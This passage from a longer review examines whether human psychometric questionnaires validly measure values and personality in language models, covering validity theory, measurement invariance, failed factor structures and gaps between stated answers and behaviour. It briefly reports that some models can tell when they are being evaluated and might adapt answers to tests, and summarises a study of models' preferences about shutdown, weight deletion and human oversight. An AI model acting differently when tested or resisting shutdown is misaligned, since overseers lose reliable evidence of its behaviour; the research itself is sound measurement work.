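With one situation, the coefficient is 0.20/0.75, or 0.27. With ten situations, it is 0.20/0.255, or 0.78, because the effects of particular situations partly cancel out. Running a single situation ten times helps much less. Even if the residual were entirely random variation between runs, the coefficient would rise only to 0.20/0.57, or 0.35, because every run would still include the model's response to that one situation.

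With 625 situations, as in the survey of 106 models, the coefficient would be above 0.99, so repeating the study with new situations of the same kind would hardly change how models rank by average score. But even a perfectly known average would account for only 27% of the variation between models in a single new situation, and an average from ten situations would account for about 21%. A model with a reliably high average score on self-direction might therefore still tell the daughter to be patient with her mother.

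Comparing models with people requires more evidence than comparing models with each other, because effects that all models share no longer cancel out. If every model tends to choose the more favourable option, the ranking of the models stays the same, but the whole group moves away from the human average. Averaging over 625 situations would give a very precise estimate of that gap without showing that it reflects values.

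## Whether human questionnaires measure the same thing in a model

A model that says it is "very much like" someone who looks after those close to them scores high on benevolence in Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Researchers have reason to read a person's high score as a sign of what that person cares about, because people's scores help predict how they behave. That evidence comes from studies of people, so the same score could mean something else for a model, even if the model gets it every time.

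### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid, and their accounts require different evidence to show that a model values benevolence. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) applies the best-known accounts to language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that researchers should test a construct through the network of predictions it supports, which they called a "nomological network". Schwartz's theory predicts, for example, that people who rank benevolence high will tend to rank power low. If a model values benevolence, it should notice when a user's plan would hurt the user's sister. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory if it would probably have failed were the theory false. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, imagine a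 benchmark called "IntelliBench", whose inventors say it measures general intelligence because its scores correlate with those of other benchmarks. If the other benchmarks actually reflect how much computing power went into training, the new one probably does too. Similarly, two value questionnaires could agree about a model because they share a flaw.

In 1989, Samuel Messick described validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of a score and said five kinds of evidence could contribute to that argument.

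| Kind of evidence | What it would have to show about a model's benevolence score |
|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover the main ways in which a model could care about others |
| Response process | The model's answers come from what it favours, and not from memory of a familiar questionnaire |
| Internal structure | Answers about benevolence go together more closely than answers about different values |
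| Relations to other variables | The score predicts how the model treats people in other tasks |
| Consequences | People who rely on the score, such as a company choosing a model for a counselling app, do not come to harm by it |

The benevolence items ask about the people close to the respondent, and it is unclear who is close to a chatbot. A model might answer as if the question concerned its users, people in general or an imagined family.

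Denny Borsboom and colleagues took a stricter view in 2004. They held that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Correlations, however many, cannot replace these conditions. By this standard, a questionnaire measures a model's benevolence only if something in the model is its benevolence and strengthening it would raise the score. This is awkward for interpretationists, because if valuing benevolence consists of a pattern in what the model does, and its questionnaire answers are part of that pattern, it is hard to see how the value could cause them. But causes are easier to test in models than in people, because researchers can retrain a copy of a model and give it the questionnaire again.

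### When equal scores mean different things

Suppose that a person and a model care equally about the welfare of others. A benevolence questionnaire has "measurement invariance" if the two are then equally likely to give each answer:

probability of an answer, given benevolence and group = probability of the answer, given benevolence

Psychologists check for this when they use a test in a new language or culture. They often describe the answer to a single item as follows:

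answer = baseline + loading × benevolence + noise

The loading is how much the answer rises with each unit of the value, and the baseline is what a respondent with none of the value would answer. Suppose people have a baseline of 1 and a loading of 1. Post-training may have taught models to describe themselves as caring, so suppose models have a baseline of 4.5 and a loading of 0.1. Ignoring noise, a person with a benevolence of 3.5 and a model with none would both answer 4.5.

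If the loadings are the same and only the baselines differ, researchers can still compare models that share a baseline, just as a kitchen scale that starts at 200 grams still shows which of two bags is heavier, but they can't compare the models with people. If the loadings differ too, a one-point gap no longer represents the same difference in benevolence. Sühr and colleagues conclude that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct is different in the new group.

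Similar average scores in people and models do not establish invariance, meaning that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both. On one personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, people's average scores for the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. Many questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I am introverted" on a scale for extraversion, and researchers flip those answers before averaging. A program that answered 4 to everything would score 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

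### What counts as a sample of models

To estimate factor loadings, researchers need many respondents who differ from one another. A single model does not provide such a sample, so researchers have to create the differences themselves.

| Sample | Why the answers differ |
|---|---|
| Many runs of one model | Chance in how the model picks each token |
| One model playing many personas | The descriptions in the prompts |
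| One model continuing from random first answers | The first answer, and a tendency to stay consistent with it |
| Many models | Their training, although many share the same pre-trained network |

None of these is clearly equivalent to a group of people. Lin points out that running a model 1,000 times and analysing the results as 1,000 participants makes the findings look far more certain than they are. Separate models seem the most natural choice, but their number is misleading. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them built on a very small number of pre-trained ones.

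### Factors that fail to appear

Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures six traits, factor analysis should find roughly six groups, each made up of the items for one trait.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people in the UK, and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire covers six broad traits, and people's answers to it mostly fell into sensible groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the main group consisted almost entirely of reversed items, where agreeing indicates less of the trait, whatever trait they were about, so an item's wording apparently mattered more than its content. The other questionnaire covers dark traits such as sadistic cruelty, and these two models'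 answers to its different items were too weakly related to analyse. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so its answers to both questionnaires were unsuitable for the analysis.

Average scores would have hidden all this. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores also rose with its scores for honesty and humility, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with −0.33 in people. For GPT-4 the correlation was −0.22, also negative, as it was in people, so a researcher who checked only this correlation would have taken it as evidence that the questionnaires work for GPT-4.

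Peereboom and colleagues treat each run of a model as if it were a different person. If the runs are more like one person answering repeatedly, there is no reason to expect trait groups at all. They reply that even then the correlations between traits should have the usual sign, but a correlation that holds between people need not hold within one person, let alone between runs of one model. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

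In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) created larger differences by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 short personas, with details such as a love of hiking. None of the models reproduced the five groups found in people. A statistical model with one factor per trait scored 0.78 for GPT-4's answers and 0.79 for people's on a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is acceptable. Dividing each trait into three narrower parts raised the fit to 0.90 for people but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-4. The personas may partly explain these results, since a love of hiking is weak evidence of whether someone is anxious or tidy.

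The same answers score high on Cronbach's alpha, which rises when the items on a scale correlate. Alpha was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people. But it indicates reliability only if the assumed factors fit the answers, and for GPT-4 they did not. Studies that defend using human tests on models often cite high alphas, which are limited evidence without a check that the factors fit.

One problem was that the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Sühr and colleagues measured this by flipping each respondent's scores on reversed items, then subtracting the average of those scores from the average on ordinary items. The result is 0 for someone who answers consistently and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. More than a million people averaged close to 0, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but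 could still be chance. These are old models, and newer ones may contradict themselves less.

### Tests that agree with each other but not with behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models as one individual and did not use factor analysis. They used established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The morality questionnaire covers five concerns, including care, fairness and respect for authority.

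The models' answers were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, most models kept about as many of their answers as people did. Most also kept at least three quarters of them when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, though reversing the answer options changed many more answers. The correlations between the tests also resembled those found in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Respect for authority correlated with "benevolent sexism", the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and concern for fairness correlated with less hostility towards women (−0.37).

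Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with three kinds of behaviour. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. The models also recommended neighbourhoods to users whose profiles differed only in race, and gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to the manager.

The questionnaire scores did not match the models' behaviour. Every correlation was either weakly positive or negative, and for sexism and racism the models that behaved worse tended to get better scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth in its letters for women, praising one candidate's "warm and generous spirit". Within model families, larger models tended to show more racial bias in their housing advice and less racism on the questionnaire.

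This is a good reason not to use these questionnaires to decide which model should write letters or give housing advice. It is weaker evidence about what the questionnaires measure, because there was only one task per construct and the models came from a few families. Calling a woman warm may also be a habit picked up from old reference letters, which a questionnaire about attitudes was never meant to detect. But if so, the questionnaire score doesn't explain what the model does in the letters, and a held value is supposed to explain behaviour across many situations.

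Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements, such as the claim that women are too easily offended, trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. If so, the three correlations between the tests, which resemble those found in people, are weaker evidence that the tests measure the same thing in models. Models differ in how strongly their training discourages offensive opinions, and that difference alone could produce all three.

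### Questionnaires and replies to real queries

Jung and colleagues' tasks differed from the questionnaires in subject as well as form. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues kept the subject the same by measuring Schwartz's ten values and five personality traits in two ways. They tested eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

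For the first measurement, the models filled in a long and a short questionnaire on values, and another pair on personality. The second used 104 real queries people had sent to chatbots, forums or an advice column, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar these replies were to their own thinking and filled in the short questionnaires. A reply counts as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who rated it as more similar to their own thinking tended to score higher on benevolence, with a correlation of at least 0.30.

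Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. For each value, they averaged the log probabilities of the replies that express it, then ranked the values by this average. This gives a value profile without asking the model to describe itself. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Values | Personality traits |
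|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Agreement between the ranking from the replies and the ranking from the long value questionnaire varied widely across models. The two agreed fairly well for Qwen 2.5 72B (0.72) but not at all for Qwen 3 30B (−0.08). In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

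Song and colleagues used the human data to check whether the replies and questionnaires measure different things. They worked out the links between replies and values from four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, who identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. This shows that the two are connected in people, but the comparison isn't quite the same as the one made for models. The participants rated replies that someone else had written, which is another self-report, and nobody measured what they would have written themselves. A closer comparison would also have the models rate the replies.

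Noise is another possible reason for the low agreement. If two measurements reflect exactly the same value, their expected correlation is only:

correlation = √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

For example, if the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.74 and the reply measure has a reliability of 0.40, the correlation between them would be about 0.54 even for a model whose values were identical in both. Some evidence suggests that the reply measure is noisy. In the long value questionnaire, the value that an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% expected by chance. In the replies, it explained about 4%, which is no more than expected by chance.

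Song and colleagues conclude that models' consistent questionnaire answers do not reflect a stable disposition. Their result fits that conclusion, but their method may also be too coarse to detect one. The probability of a whole reply depends on its length, style and topic, and a model's values might account for only a little of it. Correcting for length did not close the gap between the two methods. Whatever the reason, these questionnaires do not show which of the replies a model is likely to write.

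### Recognising what a question measures

Models can easily tell what the questionnaire items are meant to measure. Song and colleagues showed models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. Average F1 scores were between 0.69 and 0.83, compared with 0.09 for the replies to real queries. A model that recognises the items about kindness can answer all of them as a kind assistant would.

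To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. In the value questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, with a drop in five of the eight models, which could be due to chance. The explanation therefore has good support for personality and weaker support for values. Rewriting can also change what an item means. The new version of "is talkative" sounds less pleasant than the original, so a model might rate the two differently without guessing the purpose of either.

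Post-training seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the share that the values explained rose from 42% to 61% with the original items but stayed at about 45% with the rewritten ones. After tuning, scores for socially approved values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in the replies to real queries they rose in only seven and fell in five.

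People tend to give answers that others would approve of, which psychologists call "social desirability bias", and post-training rewards the same tendency in models. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Models may also have seen the questionnaires during training, along with discussions of what each item measures.

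The answers could still be true. A generous person who sees that a question is about generosity can answer it honestly, but a model trained only to sound generous would give the same answer.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from its ordinary behaviour because it recognises that a question is about kindness, or that it is being tested. Developers have reported signs that some models can tell when they are being evaluated. This does not mean that these models change their answers about values, but a numbered list of statements with a six-point scale is very easy to recognise as a test, so a model that adapts to tests could easily do so here.

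### A trait or skill at answering in character

Song and colleagues also asked seven of the models to answer as members of eight groups, such as people over 80 or people on the political right. They compared the changes in the models' value profiles with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On their measure, 1 means the values shifted in the same pattern as in people and 0 means the patterns were unrelated. The average was 0.60 when the models filled in the long questionnaire, and about 0.9 for the two age groups. When the values were measured by which replies to real queries the models favoured, the average was −0.03.

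Studies that defend human tests for models often use personas too, so this result bears on them. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models and found that personality measurements were reliable and valid for some of them under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger and instruction-tuned models. Jung and colleagues count eight models in that study with high reliability and validity, and note that its sample came from adding persona descriptions to the prompts.

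Serapio-García and colleagues could also shift a model's personality in a chosen direction and, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, showed that self-ratings after such a shift can predict how the model performs in another task. That is better evidence than agreement among questionnaires, but the prompt may cause both the self-ratings and the task performance. An actor told to play a nervous man will tick "nervous" on a form and also stammer on stage. The form correctly describes the character, and a questionnaire may likewise be valid for the persona a model has adopted in one conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about the default assistant. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García himself describes models changing how they "mimic personality depending on the user".

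Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reach a favourable conclusion without using personas. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a survey of 13 statements about shopping on Amazon. The statements covered how useful and easy to use its product recommendations are, and whether the respondent will buy there again. To get varied answers, they filled in one random answer and had the model answer the rest with all the earlier answers in view, repeating this 500 times per model. GPT-4o's answers had alphas above 0.9, and its ratings of usefulness and ease of use accounted for 44% of the variation in its intention to buy, compared with 60% in people.

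A model that sees a very positive first answer and continues in the same way will produce high alphas whether or not it has any attitude to Amazon. It also doesn't shop there, so when it agrees that it will "definitely purchase products again", it must be answering as an imagined customer. These imagined customers differed from real ones, since ease of use affected people's intention to buy about three times as much as usefulness did, while usefulness had the larger effect in all four models. Li and colleagues count the models as matching people because both effects were positive.

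The third favourable study, *MindShift*, uses the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical test with 567 true-or-false statements. Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) chose it partly because the purpose of its statements is not obvious. The test also has scales that detect careless or inconsistent answering, and these flagged one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" 96% of the time.

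Vasiliuk and colleagues gave models 100 short personas and added descriptions of psychological traits in different strengths. One description for depression has the persona judge its own prospects and abilities negatively. In large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families, strong descriptions moved the MMPI score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time. Most alphas were around 0.8, as in people. They conclude that the MMPI is a valid measure of personality traits in models.

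Their results show that the models understand the descriptions and can work out how such a person would answer indirect statements. The results also seem to satisfy part of Borsboom's account, because changing the instructions caused the score to change. But to show that the score measures an attribute of the model, the researchers would have to change that attribute and keep the instructions the same.

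Scores can also predict behaviour without measuring the trait the scale is named after. In *MindShift*, models with higher depression scores more often changed their answers to one set of reasoning questions when the request became more polite or more rude (a correlation of 0.78). Sensitivity to wording is a more likely explanation than low mood, since it could affect answers to both the depression test and the reasoning questions.

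A model that can play many characters may still have a character of its own, as most actors do. But if it can give coherent answers for nearly any profile, the coherence of its default answers doesn't show that they describe the model. Better evidence would be a default profile that predicts what the model does in unfamiliar tasks when the prompt doesn't describe that profile.

### Tests built for models

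Many critics of human questionnaires want researchers to build new tests for models. Sühr and colleagues compare testing models with human questionnaires to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. They suggest that researchers first find out how models differ in behaviour and then define constructs that capture those differences. Some human constructs, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and some useful new constructs may not apply to people.

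Lin proposes keeping the role that a construct plays in human psychology while allowing for a different mechanism. For example, conscientiousness in a model might mean that it works systematically and sticks to a goal, without assuming that it has self-discipline. Benevolence could similarly mean that it tends to protect the interests of the people a request affects. To measure this, researchers could sample requests from ordinary use, including some that don't mention kindness, and check whether the results predict what the model does with new requests. This would also avoid questions that don't suit a chatbot, such as those about its family.

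Some early attempts look promising. Lin describes a test by Ma and colleagues that measures whether a model associates 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative feeling, instead of asking the model about its outlook. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models wrote. Sentiment is much simpler than a value, though, and close to what the test already measures. Lin also cites Generative Psychometrics for Values, but some of the structure in its scores may come from the scorer.

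New tests would still have the older problems. Their designers would have to decide what counts as a sample of models, and a test calibrated on this year's models may not suit next year's. Developers can also train for a test once it is public. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend tests that stay close to real tasks but keep the theory behind the human ones, so that they cover all the important parts of a construct. The results would be harder to compare with human ones, because a benevolence score based on a model's handling of thousands of requests has no counterpart in a survey of people. This would matter little to someone choosing a model for a counselling app, but it would prevent someone else from using the test to find out whether models value benevolence more than people do.

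## Whether a model's ratings, choices, writing and actions agree

A model that values people's independence should give high ratings to advice that respects it, choose that advice over alternatives, write similar advice, and act accordingly when it has the tools. Researchers can check this by presenting the same situation to a model in several ways and comparing the responses.

### Why a new kind of response tests more than a repeat

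Suppose a model reads "You are entitled to set boundaries with your mother" and rates it "very much like me". If researchers repeat the question, they will probably get a similar rating, whether the model favours independence or just tends to give high ratings. Averaging repeated ratings reduces random error but does not remove errors caused by the rating format.

Ratings, choices and writing are prone to different errors. A habit of giving high ratings would favour boundaries and patience equally, so it can't explain why a model chooses one over the other. The order of the options could affect that choice, but not advice the model writes itself, where no options are listed. If a model favours boundaries in all three formats, the agreement is therefore harder to explain without something like a preference.

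A model's ratings and choices can still agree for reasons other than its values. If setting boundaries is clearly the better advice for this daughter, any competent adviser will rate it higher and choose it, whatever else the adviser values. Ratings and choices can also differ without being inconsistent, because asking a model what resembles its own thinking is different from asking it what someone else should do.

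### One situation, four kinds of response

Chetvergov and colleagues designed STONIC to make such comparisons on a large scale. They took 5,144 situations from four collections covering social situations, everyday dilemmas, moral choices and conflicts over the use of AI. Each situation comes with two ready-made responses, or five in the smallest collection. They tested 35 configurations, meaning models with fixed settings. All were open models, most of them small, and 15 had no instruction tuning.

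Each configuration rated the ready-made responses one at a time, by picking one of six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In separate requests, it chose which of two responses was closer to what it would do or endorse, once for each order of the pair. It also wrote a short free answer with no options shown. Finally, it chose between its own free answer and each ready-made response.

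To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave each pair of responses a score of 1 if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if it had rated both the same. They averaged the scores within each collection, and then across the four collections with equal weight:

effect = average score − 0.5

A model whose ratings are unrelated to its choices gets 0, and one that always chooses what it rated higher gets 0.5. An effect counted as supported only if it was statistically significant and positive in at least three collections, and stayed positive when the researchers left out any one collection. At least 80% of the responses in every collection also had to be usable.

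Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers to calculate the effect, and ten of them passed every check. The median effect among those ten was 0.228, so a typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The other seven also had positive effects in all four collections, and they seem to have failed mainly because too many of their answers were unusable. Of the 18 configurations with no result, 14 lacked instruction tuning and often ignored the required format.

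A model's rating therefore helps predict its later choice. How much this reveals about values is less clear, because in many dilemmas one option may simply be better. The effect was about half as large in the collection with five responses per situation (0.120, against roughly 0.23 in the others). People with different values identify with those responses to different degrees, so the better answer may be less obvious.

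### From responses to value profiles

The researchers also turned each kind of response into a ranking of Schwartz's ten values, using ValueLlama, the same scorer as in Generative Psychometrics for Values. Within a model, the median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.43 for ratings and free answers, and 0.50 for choices and free answers.

The 0.73 correlation is partly a product of the method. When a situation has only two ready-made responses, the rating profile and the choice profile both come from the difference between the same two texts. If the model chooses the response it rated higher, the two profiles have to point in the same direction. A free answer is a new text that the scorer has to label, so any scoring errors will lower the correlation between its profile and the others.

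The table shows how the ten values ranked on average for each kind of response and for a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which the researchers gave separately. The number of configurations per column ranges from 14 for the questionnaire to 34 for free answers.

| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
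| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity ranked second to last on the questionnaire but near the top on every other measure. Within a model, the questionnaire ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking from free answers, with a median correlation of 0.04. The questionnaire doesn't describe the same situations as the other measures, so some of this difference may come from its subject matter.

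In one situation, apparently about a difficult marriage, GLM-4.7-Flash's ratings and choices conflicted in a way that an average would hide. The model gave its highest rating to a reply that recommends personal growth and a support network. When it compared the five replies in pairs, a different reply won all eight of its comparisons. That reply beat the top-rated one regardless of which was shown first. The model's free answer recommended consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources. A good adviser might suggest all of these things, so the free answer doesn't contradict the rating or the choices.

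The scoring method also affects the result. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five scoring methods on the same free-form answers. ValueLlama found no value in 47% of them, while each of the other four methods found at least one in more than 96%. ValueLlama ranked universalism ninth of the ten values, but a method that combined ValueLlama's usual first step with a different classifier ranked it first. The most accurate method, judged against the labels that most human annotators chose, found several values in nearly every answer.

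The methods almost always showed that a model's free answers resemble its ratings and choices for the same situation more than those for a random one. The evidence that a link exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size. The researchers required enough free answers with a detectable value in every collection. No configuration met this requirement, and they present the profile comparisons as exploratory.

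### Models prefer their own answers

The largest effect in STONIC was the models' preference for their own writing. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the ready-made response) to 1 (always choosing its own), the median was 0.79 across the 17 configurations that passed the checks, and the lowest was 0.51. A pair counted as 0 if the model's choice changed with the order of the responses.

This preference may reflect the values in the models' answers, but there are simpler explanations. The prompt for free answers asked what to do and why, whereas some of the ready-made responses only briefly describe an action, so models may prefer the fuller text. They may also favour text to which they assign a high probability, as they usually do to their own. Three of the 17 configurations had no instruction tuning, so the preference does not depend entirely on training a model to be an assistant. Researchers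 could test these explanations by having each model choose between its own answer and one of similar length from another model.

Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten chose the first option more often and eight chose the second more often. The most affected configuration chose the first option about 66% of the time.

### How researchers read off the answer

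Even a single survey question can give different results depending on how researchers extract the answer. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. Besides answer-letter probabilities and written replies, they tested a method that looks at the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", and calculates its perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more likely:

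weight of an option = (1 / its perplexity) / (sum of 1 / perplexity for all options)

All three methods gave noticeably different results when the researchers changed the prompt style, reversed the options or relabelled them. The perplexity method was the most stable overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. For some models, even measuring the letter "A" with a space in front instead of without one changed the top answer to more than half of the questions.

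Shen and colleagues also checked whether survey answers predicted how models judged actions. In one scenario, used for a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in. The main character either prepares a room or looks for a nearby assisted living facility. Models rated each action, and in most cases these ratings correlated with the survey answers at only 0.1 to 0.3.

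Some of that weakness may come from the scenarios, since finding a good facility nearby hardly shows that someone doesn't care about family. The test also measured models' judgments of a character's actions, not the models' own actions.

The length of an answer also matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) compared short decisions with long answers from five small, now old model families, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For the short decisions, models decided dilemmas such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. Values such as honesty and courage favour telling people, while privacy and independence favour keeping quiet. Nair and Wang treated each side's values as a team and estimated the weight of each value with TrueSkill, a method for rating individual players from the results of team games.

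In the long version, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the most important. The earlier a value appeared, the higher it scored. These scores correlated only weakly with the scores from short decisions. Scores from 5-argument answers also agreed only weakly with scores from longer answers, and post-training brought modest improvements.

The order of arguments may not measure preference well, because a writer might open with the most obvious point instead of the most important one. Some of the disagreement was also noise. For example, OLMo 7B ordered values quite differently when it answered the same prompt again, which limits how well its long answers could match anything else. Nair and Wang found more consistency on everyday dilemmas than on social issues such as crime and technology.

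### Changing only the instrument

Studies of AI preferences often disagree, but they usually differ in models, questions and prompts all at once. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked the same eight models about the same 15 outcomes and changed only the instrument, the prompt format used to draw out a preference. The outcomes were ones that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and keeping memories between conversations. Each model answered each of the five instruments five times.

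One instrument had the model choose between two outcomes, and another had it predict which it would choose. Two others offered the model points but attached an outcome to one of the options, and measured how intense the outcome had to become before the model gave up the points. One described the intensity in numbers and the other in words. The last had the model state an exchange rate between outcomes directly.

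Similar methods gave similar rankings of the outcomes. Choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and the two points tests at 0.86. But choices had essentially no correlation with the numerical points test (0.01) and a negative correlation with the verbal one (−0.29). Hung had to write part of the verbal test and can't entirely rule out that a reversed scale produced the negative result, but that would not explain the lack of correlation with the numerical test.

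Hung then traced the sources of variation in the scores, using the five models with complete enough answers. Of the variation between models, 87.6% depended on the instrument. In 200 simulated studies without an instrument effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average and never more than 44.2%.

The 87.6% figure covers only differences between models, so it doesn't mean that 87.6% of a model's preferences are artefacts. The five models had similar rankings, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.95. If their preferences were identical, there would be no real differences to find, and the instruments' share could approach 100% even if every instrument ranked most outcomes correctly. A more relevant figure for one model's ranking also includes the part that all the models share. By Hung's variance estimates, the instrument still accounts for a large share of the variation in that ranking, about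 70%, leaving out differences between repeats.

Hung's estimates also show how little repetition helps. The coefficient below indicates how reliably a set of instruments captures what is distinctive about a model's ranking:

coefficient = 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196 / instruments + 0.328 / (instruments × repeats))

With five instruments and five repeats, it is 0.35. Doubling the repeats raises it only to 0.38, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, if new ones differ from each other as much as these five do.

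Results for individual outcomes differed widely from the average. The instruments distinguished the models reliably on human oversight, with a coefficient of 0.89. They showed no stable differences between models on four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the option to leave a distressing conversation, but this may be because the models agree about them.

Hung had to leave three models out of the main analysis, including Claude Opus 4.8. It refused 18% of the scored requests and gave an exchange rate of zero in every usable answer. Zero might be a considered refusal to trade such outcomes against each other, but this method can't handle a rate of zero.

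### Stated values and choices

Researchers often borrow a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the preferences a model states, and revealed preferences, those inferred from its choices in concrete situations. Song and colleagues compared models' questionnaire answers with the replies they were likely to give and found only a weak relation. Other studies have found a similarly weak relation between stated preferences and explicit choices.

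In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten models answered a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and chose actions in the questions based on Reddit posts. The two value profiles correlated at 0.32 on average. For 47 people who answered the questionnaire and about 110 of the Reddit questions, the average correlation was 0.41. Each profile has only ten values, so this difference is far too small to show that people are more consistent than models.

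The models made almost identical choices, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair of profiles. The average human profile matched the average model profile just as closely (0.99), although individual people differed widely. The options offer a simpler explanation for this agreement than models having learned typical human values. If the action representing security is usually sensible and the one representing power is usually unpleasant, most people and models would choose security more often, even if they cared little about it compared with other things. The profiles would then mainly reflect the options, and there would be no reason to expect them to match questionnaire answers.

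The models did understand what the options represented. When the researchers told four of them to pick the action that best reflected a particular value, they were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value, with a drop of up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call this "role-play resistance". But someone who values achievement doesn't always choose it, so the lower scores may mean the models were playing the role more realistically.

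*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the gap between models' stated and revealed preferences depends on whether the models may decline to choose. The researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models stated their preferences by comparing pairs of values in the abstract, and revealed them by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas about AI risk. In some versions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

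| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher in general, for example up from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models can answer neutrally in the abstract comparisons, only their firmer preferences remain, and these predict their choices better. When neutral answers were also available in the dilemmas, many models gave them so often that too few choices remained for a meaningful ranking, so the low correlations in that version are weak evidence that the models' words and choices conflict.

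"Depends" is often a sensible answer, as when a model is asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness. A model can decline to rank the two in the abstract, then choose privacy in one dilemma and truthfulness in another, without contradicting itself, because the right choice varies by case.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. If stated rankings guide choices, this reminder should do little to move choices away from them. A few models' choices moved closer to their rankings, but many moved further away, as the Claude models' choices consistently did. However, a ranked list of 16 values is a clumsy instruction and may have distracted the models from the details of each dilemma.

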